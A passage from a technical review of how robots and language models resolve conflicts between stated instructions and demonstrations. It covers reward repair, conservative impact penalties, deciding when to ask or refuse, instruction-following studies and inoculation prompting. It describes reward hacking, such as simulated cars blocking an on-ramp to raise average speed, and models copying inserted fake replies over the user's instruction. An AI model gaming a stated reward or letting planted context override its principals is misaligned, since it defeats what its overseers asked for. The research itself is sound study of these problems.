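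Most of the benefit seems to come from how the method weighted the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But only an explanation justifies the weighting, because it gives a reason to assume that people attended to the named feature. People who watched the robot instead of getting an explanation often misidentified what it had got wrong.

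Variance is a poor way to detect consistent errors. If all the cups ended on the middle shelf, the final height would hardly vary and the robot would treat it as well specified. If six cups ended on the top shelf and three on the middle one, the robot would have reason to ask which shelf was intended.

### Asking about what the person expects

A goal can also fail because the person misunderstands the robot's situation. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. If the person mixes up the switches, any reward they expect to lead the robot to safety will lead it to danger, so no single reward function is right in both the person's model of the task and the robot's.

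They therefore look for the expectations behind the reward, meaning the states the person wants the robot to reach or avoid. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. In the person's model of the task, find the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which the person may want to avoid.
2. In the robot's model, look for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids everything on the other list.
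3. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, then try again.

Suppose the person thinks the top shelf is solid, but the robot knows it is loose. In the person's model, every good plan ends with the cup on the top shelf and unbroken. The robot can't meet both conditions, so it asks whether it has to use the top shelf and whether it has to avoid breaking the cup. The answers could show that the goal is at fault before anyone records a demonstration.

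In five types of grid world with up to 144 squares, the algorithm asked 1.4 to 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size. It never chose a policy that violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated 0.9 to 6 expectations on average. That comparison is weak because the simplified version skipped the inference that makes inverse reward design cautious. The algorithm also must be given the person's model of the task in advance, and the answers to its questions came from a program that had the correct ones.

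### Repairing a goal that is mostly right

Sometimes a person can recognize bad behavior without being able to explain which part of the goal caused it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the stated reward and learn a correction $g$ from people's preferences:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{stated}} + g$$

In each round, the learner trains a policy on the current reward. A person compares its attempts with those of a reference policy and picks the better one in each pair, and the learner adjusts the correction $g$ to fit those choices. The reference policy can be a clone of imperfect demonstrations, as it was in three of the four tests. Two extra terms in the training loss limit the changes. The first keeps $g$ small wherever the stated reward already ranked the pair correctly. The second applies where the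 ranking was wrong, and favors lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one, because most badly designed rewards are too high for some unwanted behavior.

The correction changes the stated goal only where a person's judgment contradicts it. Under the discounted reward from the start of the report, a path over the laptop has a return of 0.55 and a path around it has 0.40. If a person prefers the path around the laptop, the correction must lower the return of the path over it by more than 0.15. If they prefer the path over the laptop, the stated reward already gives that path the higher return, so the correction stays close to zero.

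The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small gardening game, each with a stated reward that led to bad behavior. In the traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, and the trained cars learned to block the on-ramp to keep slower vehicles from joining. By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, in all four tests. It also did well with a random reference policy, so the demonstrations don't have to be good. However, each result averages only three training runs, and the preferences were simulated using the true reward.

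Real people's preferences are harder to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, notes that votes can split because two options are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. Viewers comparing two videos of cup deliveries might choose almost at random if the only sign of a loose shelf is a slightly bent bracket. A standard preference learner would then conclude that the shelves are about equally good. Xing proves that no number of comparisons alone can separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. Pointing out the bracket before asking viewers to choose would help more than collecting more votes.

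## Acting while the conflict is unresolved

A robot may have to act before anyone finds out whether the goal or the demonstrations are at fault. It can merge the two sources, follow one of them, hold back or ask.

### Why multiplying the evidence can fail

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A model that learns from language will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from choices will be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them will be wrong. Perhaps Alice said "toast" to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation.

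The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \tilde\theta_2) \propto p(\theta)\,p(\tilde\theta_1 \mid \theta)\,p(\tilde\theta_2 \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true reward, and $\tilde\theta_1$ and $\tilde\theta_2$ are the rewards the two models inferred. This is correct if both models are right about how people speak and choose. If one is wrong, every possible reward gets a very low likelihood from one source or the other, and the result depends on which of these low likelihoods is largest.

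Suppose the language model gives Alice's statement a probability of 0.9 if she prefers toast, 0.001 if she prefers cake and 0.05 if she doesn't care. The choice model gives her eating record probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05 in the same three cases. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.0009 for cake and 0.0025 for not caring. If all three cases were equally likely beforehand, the robot now assigns a 58% probability to Alice not caring, although either source alone would put it at about 5%.

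Multiplication can still work well when other evidence outweighs the faulty source. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) use it in *MAVRL* to infer one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. In two small grid worlds, they corrupted one source at a time without adjusting the model. The policy kept at least 90% of its usual performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other when the demonstrations were noisier than the model assumed. Each grid had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. One demonstration can have this much influence because its likelihood includes a factor for every action in it.

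### Four flights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past choices favor cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −100 |
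| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−70** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −100 |

The last flight is best according to what Alice said, and the first is best according to her choices. Adding the weights from both sources ranks the $2 flight highest, though it isn't the best according to either source alone. It would be the best flight if an hour were worth between $0.25 and $1.33 to Alice, but her words imply $9 and her choices imply about $0.11.

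Multiplying likelihoods makes the assistant confident in this compromise. If each source reports the true weights with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the combined estimate is −5 for each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This standard deviation would be the same if the sources had agreed perfectly. The assistant would be about 92% sure that Alice wants the $2 flight, and would give the two flights the sources favored a combined probability of about four in a million.

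A weighted sum has two further problems. First, rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying the weights from Alice's choices by eight doesn't change which flight they favor, but it gives the $1 flight the highest total in the sum. Second, a compromise can lose something that Alice would get by following either source alone. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights include a checked bag and the $2 flight doesn't. Either source alone would lead to a flight with a bag, but the sum leads to the $2 flight.

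### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose mixing the behavior that the two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one. It has four steps:

1. Choose a proportion $b$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of attempts in which a share $b$ comes from optimizing the first reward and the rest from optimizing the second.
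3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new proportions to build up a distribution of possible rewards.

If $F$ is the list of average features that a behavior produces, such as cost and hours, then every reward $\theta$ in the distribution leads to

$$F_\theta = \alpha F_1 + (1-\alpha) F_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The true return is a weighted sum of these features, so it lies between the returns from following the two sources. Following any reward in the distribution is therefore no worse, on average, than following the worse source. This guarantee is modest, because picking a source by coin toss has the same worst case. The guarantee assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed features and that the robot stays in the environment where it made the inference.

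The flights show why that last condition matters. A half-and-half mixture takes the $1 and $9 flights equally often. The only weights that make these two equally good, and better than the other two, are positive, as if Alice enjoyed spending money and sitting on planes. These weights do no harm with the original four flights, but an assistant using them would book a $20 flight that took 20 hours.

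#### What a combined reward should preserve

Krasheninnikov and colleagues judge methods by four desiderata:

- The distribution should allow each feature's weight to come from either source, because each source may be wrong about different features.
- It should allow every trade-off between those of the two sources, such as valuing an hour at $2.
- Where both sources lead to the same behavior, it should keep that behavior.
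- It should lead to each source's preferred behavior about equally often, even if one source uses larger numbers.

No method in the paper fully meets all four. The table covers the main methods, including MIRD-IF, a variant that simulates behavior from every combination of the two sources' feature weights.

| Method | Weights from either source | Trade-offs in between | Keeps shared behavior | Balanced |
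|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Partly | No |
| Multiplying Gaussian likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A "yes" in the first two columns means only that the probability is above zero, so the Gaussian method passes with a probability of four in a million. MIRD fails the second test in the flight example. If an hour is worth $1 to Alice, the $2 flight is best, but MIRD only mixes the flights at the two extremes.

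The first and third desiderata conflict, because a robot that allows for the possibility that both sources are wrong has to keep more options open and so gets less done.

### Making dough and then pausing

To test the methods, Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined them with a planner that avoids closing off options. It adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed to prevent a robot with a badly specified reward from doing irreversible damage. The adapted version measures how much an action $a$ reduces what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$), and averages this over the possible rewards $r$:

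$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\right)\right]$$

The robot then picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the robot is. The original method penalizes whole plans with a large impact. The adapted version applies the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can begin a high-impact plan and stop just before the step that would remove an option.

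In the simulated kitchen, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible. Suppose the dough is ready, cake and toast are equally likely to be the right dish, the right dish is worth 1, and each step of waiting reduces that value by 2%. Making the cake has an expected return of 0.5 and an impact of 0.49, because it rules out toast. With $\lambda = 1$, making the cake scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the robot waits.

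When one reward favored only cake and the other only toast, the right behavior was to make dough and then stop. Adding the rewards always led the robot to make toast, which had the larger reward. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the robot was least likely to follow only the larger reward, but it sometimes did nothing because the inferred rewards occasionally penalized dough.

In another test, one reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, since neither source would lead to pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, in case both 3s were mistakes and Alice really wanted pasta. The better choice depends on how much one trusts the sources.

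In the last test, both rewards favored cake, and every method except the Gaussian one made it. The Gaussian method did not because it left about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake.

These are tiny problems with known rules. MIRD would be hard to scale up because each sample from the distribution requires a new round of inverse reinforcement learning.

Pausing also helps only if new information arrives. Otherwise the robot faces the same choice at the next step and waits again. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes an agent that will learn the true reward later and can't learn anything about it before then. The best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offers no principled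 way to choose it, and proposes adjusting $\lambda$ during operation to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This presumably requires someone to recognize those outcomes.

A cautious robot could pick up the cup and carry it around the lamp, since it must do this for either shelf. If it had to put the cup down before anyone answered, the middle shelf would be safer, because someone could move the cup up later but couldn't undo a fall from a loose shelf. A cautious robot may therefore choose the demonstrated outcome even when the instruction is more likely to be right.

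### Asking a useful question

Two questions would be enough in the flight example. If Alice prefers the $6 flight to the $2 one, an hour is worth more than $1.33 to her, and the assistant only has to ask whether she would rather have the $9 flight. If she prefers the $2 flight, it asks whether she would rather have the $1 flight.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward, then refine it by showing the person pairs of trajectories and asking which is better. The robot picks the pair $Q$ with the highest expected information gain:

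$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[H(q \mid Q, \omega)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the answer, $b$ is the robot's current belief and $\omega$ is the person's true reward weights. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be. If someone doesn't mind which side of the lamp the cup passes, both terms are 1 bit for a question about it, and the robot learns nothing by asking. If the robot can't tell which shelf the person wants but the person knows, the robot gains 1 bit by asking. An older method ignored the second term, so a question with two identical trajectories counted as ideal.

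Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as asking questions first, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. They also prove that the robot should stop asking when no question would provide enough information to justify asking it. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration.

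They then compared one demonstration and 15 questions with five demonstrations alone. Fifteen people trained a real robot arm both ways, and they significantly preferred the result with questions. They didn't find the process easier, though, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. (This study used the older way of choosing questions.)

More demonstrations didn't always help. On a simulated arm that was hard to control well, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the demonstrations, which moved the initial belief away from the true reward. Their method also multiplies likelihoods, so the proof about the best order assumes that the method's model of the demonstrator is right.

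#### When to ask, act or refuse

Questions take up people's time, so a robot shouldn't ask about everything. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the decision from the cost of each kind of error. An operator fills in a table of losses:

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A language model classifies the instruction ten times and rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A regression converts these answers into probabilities for the four columns, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous. The expected loss is $5(1-p)$ for acting and $p$ for asking, so the robot should act only if $p$ is above 5/6. If the instruction is instead either clear or unsafe, the robot should act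 only if $p$ is above 18/19 and refuse if $p$ is below 2/5.

Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household tasks, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the same models with the loss table in their prompt and 0.83 for a plain prompt. In new settings the advantage was smaller and often not statistically significant. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six model setups, but the plain prompt carried out only one across all six, so most of the benefit came from handling the other kinds of instruction. CATWAY also needed 11 model calls per decision instead of one, and it acted at once on only 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

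CATWAY has no column for a conflict between an instruction and demonstrations, but one can treat the conflict as ambiguity. In the previous section's example, the top shelf was still 72% likely after three cups were placed on the middle shelf because of one shared cause. That is below the threshold of 5/6, so the robot should ask. If the top shelf might be loose, the stricter threshold for unsafe instructions applies, and the robot should still ask.

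The wording of the question matters too. In Derner's tests the robot asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" Someone who doesn't know that the shelf is loose would repeat the instruction, so the robot should mention the problem in its question. Derner's analysis accounts for this in principle, because asking is worthwhile only if the benefit of a better second decision outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

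### Should explicit statements win by default?

The simplest rule is to give one source priority. Usually the learner follows the instruction on whatever the instruction mentions and follows the demonstrations on the rest. *JEDI* (2026) describes a robot policy that behaves roughly like this. When the instruction didn't specify the order in which to handle the objects, the policy followed the demonstrated order in 84% of simulated attempts. On a real robot, when eight demonstrations conflicted with the instruction, the policy followed the instruction in 8 of 10 trials.

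One argument for this default is that it lets people correct a robot. If an instruction counts as one more piece of evidence, a few old demonstrations can outweigh it, as in the previous section. Someone who wanted to change the robot's behavior would then have to record new demonstrations instead of just telling it what to do.

People can also state wishes that their behavior doesn't show. If Alice is trying to give up cake, a robot that learns from her habits will keep serving it. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they themselves do. If so, copying their driving would be a mistake.

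The main argument against always putting the stated goal first is that people often leave out what matters when they state it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Past bookings might have shown that the traveler avoids long layovers, but an agent that always put the stated goal first would still book the cheapest flight.

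Ellis and Huang also tested the two sources directly. They asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be how people write instructions.

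The gap is small on average but differs between people. Choices worked better for about half, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. The test also favors choices by design, because it defines success as predicting what people choose next. By that measure, an agent that keeps serving Alice cake does well even if she always regrets eating it.

Letting people pick the default themselves may not help. When participants had to choose which of the two agents would act for them, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by guessing.

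## Whether trained models follow the instruction or the examples

When an instruction and examples conflict, which one a language model or robot policy follows usually depends on what it learned in training, not on a programmed rule, so researchers have to measure it.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a prompt might contain several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review for the model to label.

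Early evidence suggested that the labels in the examples hardly needed to be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of predicting the label, and performance generally fell by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points in several models. The examples apparently showed the models what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from, while the models could already do the task itself, such as judging a review.

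Some tasks can only be learned from the examples. In one test from *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. Suppose seven examples fit addition, such as "3 ? 2 = 5", and one fits multiplication, "3 ? 4 = 12". If each example has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and a wrong example is equally likely to use either of two other operations, the odds favor addition over multiplication by about 34 million to one.

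Real models did much worse than this calculation would suggest. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven correct examples outnumbered the wrong one. For one model, Qwen3-4B, 81% of the new errors matched the operation in the single wrong example. (If addition, subtraction and multiplication were the only options, random errors would match it about half the time.)

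Jiao and colleagues then looked for the conflict inside the network using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from its internal activity. The probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but a preference for an answer emerged only in the late ones. In their illustration, the correct operation ended up with a probability of 53% when the examples were clean. When one example was wrong, the correct operation had 39% and the wrong one had 22%.

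They also identified the attention heads involved, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Switching off five to ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to a relative 11%, while switching off random heads reduced it. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%, so these heads explain only part of its problem.

Correct examples can mislead a model too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labeled reviews, each with an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. They edited reviews, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. When they edited all 32, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96% to 57%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98% to 66%.

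Neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did much less harm as replacements, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the edited examples to reverse the apparent sentiment, and then did the same with ordinary reviews. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

### Examples that contradict the instruction

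*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests models on instructions that conflict with the examples. In one test, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then contains up to 50 inserted exchanges in which the model appears to have answered "EU", followed by one more question. Other instructions require a fuller reply, such as a translation into Russian when the inserted replies are in French. The table shows how often models followed the instruction, averaged over different numbers of inserted replies.

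| Model | Fixed phrase | Fuller reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of 13 models | 27% | 43% |

General ability did not predict these results well, especially for fixed phrases. The variety of the replies mattered more. Examples swayed three models about as easily when they had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" as when they had to give fixed phrases, even though classifying required them to read the question. The models resisted the examples at least as well when writing varied facts about a set topic as they did in the tasks with fuller replies. Tests with one-word answers may therefore exaggerate how easily examples override instructions in ordinary conversations.

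Whether some models followed the instruction depended on its content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions to state a fact or express a liking for being helpful, but only 6% of instructions to state the opposite. In the second case, the instruction conflicted with both the inserted replies and what the model had learned in training.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate for fuller replies from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. These models all date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Asking a model what it will do cannot replace testing it. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the fixed-phrase instructions only 14% of the time, but it did so in 93% of those trials.

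### When a robot repeats its training

For a robot policy, the conflicting examples are usually in the training data, not the prompt. Suppose that every demonstration in a particular kitchen shows someone putting a cup on the middle shelf. The camera image is then enough to predict the action, so behavioral cloning gives the network little reason to use the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

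$$P(a \mid o,l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a,o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is the image and $l$ is the instruction. If the image alone gives the familiar action a probability of 98% and a new one 2%, the instruction has to favor the new action by more than 49 to 1 to make it more likely.

Fang and colleagues tested how much policies rely on the image by removing the instructions from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark mentioned earlier. π0.5, a successor to π0, still succeeded 52% of the time, down from 97%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, succeeded 69% of the time, also down from 97%. But on a group of tasks that all share one scene, each succeeded only about 10% of the time.

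They then gave the policies new instructions in familiar scenes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change, replacing only the object named in the instruction with another visible one. Their tests included two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table shows how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the old one instead.

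| Test | Policy | New task | Old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| | π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robot | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

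The familiar object causes part of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The remaining failures suggest that the policies also had trouble carrying out tasks they had rarely or never been trained on.

One remedy is to exaggerate the effect of the instruction, as Frans and colleagues did with goals. It combines the policy's action with the instruction, $a_l$, and its action without it, $a_0$:

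$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_l - a_0)$$

Suppose the robot would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 4 cm left with it. At $\omega = 1.5$ it moves 1 cm left, and at $\omega = 3$ it moves 8 cm right. If $\omega$ is too large, the robot's movements become inaccurate. With a separately trained vision-only model supplying $a_0$, this method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13% to 22% and reduced repeats of the old task from 61% to 36%.

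A few demonstrations of the alternatives helped more. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot on 20 demonstrations of each main task and tested it on four alternatives. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when it was trained on no demonstrations of the alternatives, and in 22 when it was trained on two of each. Adding the correction above raised this to 30.

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) reports more encouraging results for a world-action model trained on up to 30,000 hours of robot data. In one test, the instruction changed from a green cup to a blue one just as the gripper reached the green cup, and later changed to an orange one. The robot briefly continued toward each old target before turning away, and it ended by grasping the orange cup. In another test, it put a cup into a shoebox although a shoe was beside it. Earlier, weaker versions of the model often continued the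 original action after the instruction changed.

These are single runs chosen as illustrations, with no success rates. The team also ran 295 trials with fixed instructions, and the robot reached only the correct object or container in 83% of them. It did worst on phrases that refer to order, such as "second from the left", at 13% for picking up and 27% for placing. Only 0.13% of its training instructions referred to order.

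These results don't contradict the others, because *GE-Act 2.0* was tested in new scenes, where it had seen no task demonstrated. Two other world-action models failed in scenes where they had seen a task demonstrated, so the variety of the training data may matter more than the type of model. Fine-tuning GE-Act 2.0 on one task per scene and then changing the instruction could test this.

### Ignoring an instruction or reinterpreting it

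If a robot puts a cup on the middle shelf when told to use the top one, it may have ignored the instruction, or it may have learned from the demonstrations that "top shelf" means the middle one. Telling it to use the bottom shelf would help distinguish these explanations. A robot that ignores instructions would still use the middle shelf, while one that had misunderstood only "top shelf" should use the bottom one.

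Jiang and colleagues ran similar checks on π0.5. On one group of tasks, replacing the object names with random nouns lowered its success at the original task only from 98% to 97%. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered it to 65%. So the policy responds to language, but the object's name has little influence on which object it picks up.

Linear probes could also identify the new target almost perfectly from the network's representation of the instruction. But the instruction contains the target's name, so the probes could succeed even if the network had not connected that name to the right object. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up.

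Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this attention caused the error. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and observe the result, as Jiao and colleagues did by switching off attention heads. Grant, Zhao and Wang used another such method, activation injection, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of more than 25,000 robot episodes. They found that vision dominated language.

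For language models, the conversations in Camassa and Shiller are consistent with both explanations. The user keeps asking questions without objecting to the earlier replies, so a model could reasonably infer that those replies were acceptable. A secondary version of the test removes this reason by telling the model that the replies were inserted, but the main results come from the version that doesn't tell it. Some of Hermes-4's written reasoning is evidence against reinterpretation, because the model correctly worked through the conflict but still copied the inserted replies.

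In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how an instruction and an example interact. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray…". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word from 18% to 2%.

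They then inserted one sentence after the instruction without explaining why it was there. The table shows the four types in simplified sentences.

| Inserted sentence | How it uses the word | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | "Letter" means a mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" has its usual meaning | Preference switches back to "mouse" |
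| She mailed the mouse | "Mouse" means a letter | Preference switches back to "mouse" |
| She mailed the letter | "Letter" has its usual meaning | "Letter" becomes less likely, but stays ahead |

The inserted sentences had little effect without the instruction, so they can't have caused the reversals alone. The reversals are what we would expect if the model used the inserted sentence to reinterpret the instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky caution that priming, in which a word becomes more likely because it appeared recently, could also contribute. But simple priming doesn't explain the last row, where "letter" becomes less likely just after the model has read it.

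Another ambiguity in the test is that the instruction concerns how to interpret "letter", not which word to write, so a model that completes the sentence with "mouse" may not be disobeying it. A clearer test would ask the model what "letter" means in a new sentence.

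## Training on flawed examples with the flaw named in the instruction

When an example conflicts with its instruction, a developer can change the instruction to match. For the two cup demonstrations that cross the laptop, the instruction could become "Put the cup on the top shelf and carry it over the laptop", which makes the crossing part of the request. After training, the robot gets the ordinary instruction again. Ideally, it keeps what it learned about reaching the shelf but no longer carries the cup over the laptop.

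This technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced it for language models at about the same time, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioral cloning applied to written responses. The method resembles hindsight relabeling, but a relabeled instruction may omit the broken rule, whereas an inoculation prompt includes an instruction to break it. RECAP's advantage labels also mark bad data in the input, but they require a judgment about each action, while one inoculation prompt can cover a whole dataset.

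### Why naming the flaw reduces what the model learns

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the effect by treating the training examples as an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, s)} + \text{constant}$$

Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the target probability, or how often response $y$ follows request $x$ in the training data, and $\pi_0(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability that the model gives this response before training when the prompt includes instruction $s$. $\beta$ sets the scale, and the constant doesn't affect what the model learns. The more $q$ exceeds $\pi_0$, the more strongly training pushes the model to change.

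Suppose a flawed response has a target probability of 0.6. If its probability under a neutral prompt is 0.01, the log ratio is ln(0.6/0.01), or 4.09. If a prompt that names the flaw raises the probability to 0.5, the log ratio falls to 0.18, so the model has little left to learn from the flaw even though the examples are the same.

A good inoculation prompt preserves the pressure to learn every other trait. Suppose every training response is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model would normally do each of these 1% of the time. Each trait contributes 4.6 to the log ratio. If the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability of Spanish to 90%, Spanish contributes only 0.1, while capital letters still contribute 4.6.

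This doesn't explain why the lesson carries over once the prompt is gone. Wichers and colleagues add a simple assumption, that a trait changes under the ordinary prompt by $k$ times as much as it changes under the training prompt:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels of the trait under the ordinary prompt, before and after training. $T_{\text{target}}$ is its level in the examples, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the level that the inoculation prompt produces before training. Suppose $k = 1$ and an unwanted trait starts at 10 out of 100, with a target of 80. Ordinary training raises it to 80. With an inoculation prompt that produces a level of 70, training raises it only to 20. But if the same prompt also raises a wanted trait from 20 to 60, and that trait's target is also 80, the wanted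 trait ends up at 40 instead of 80.

Both outcomes occurred with GPT-4.1 mini. When the examples were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training prevented almost all of the brevity and kept nearly all of the playfulness. When the examples were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked both traits, because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. Across 32 measurements, $k$ was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes.

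### What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues ran the Spanish test on GPT-4.1, using math problems for training and general requests for testing. The model inoculated against Spanish almost never answered in Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals, while the model inoculated against capitals never used them but still answered in Spanish. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals somewhat, which did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. However, the smaller model's behavior varied with the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, it gave capitalized English responses 75% of the time under one neutral prompt and 35% under another.

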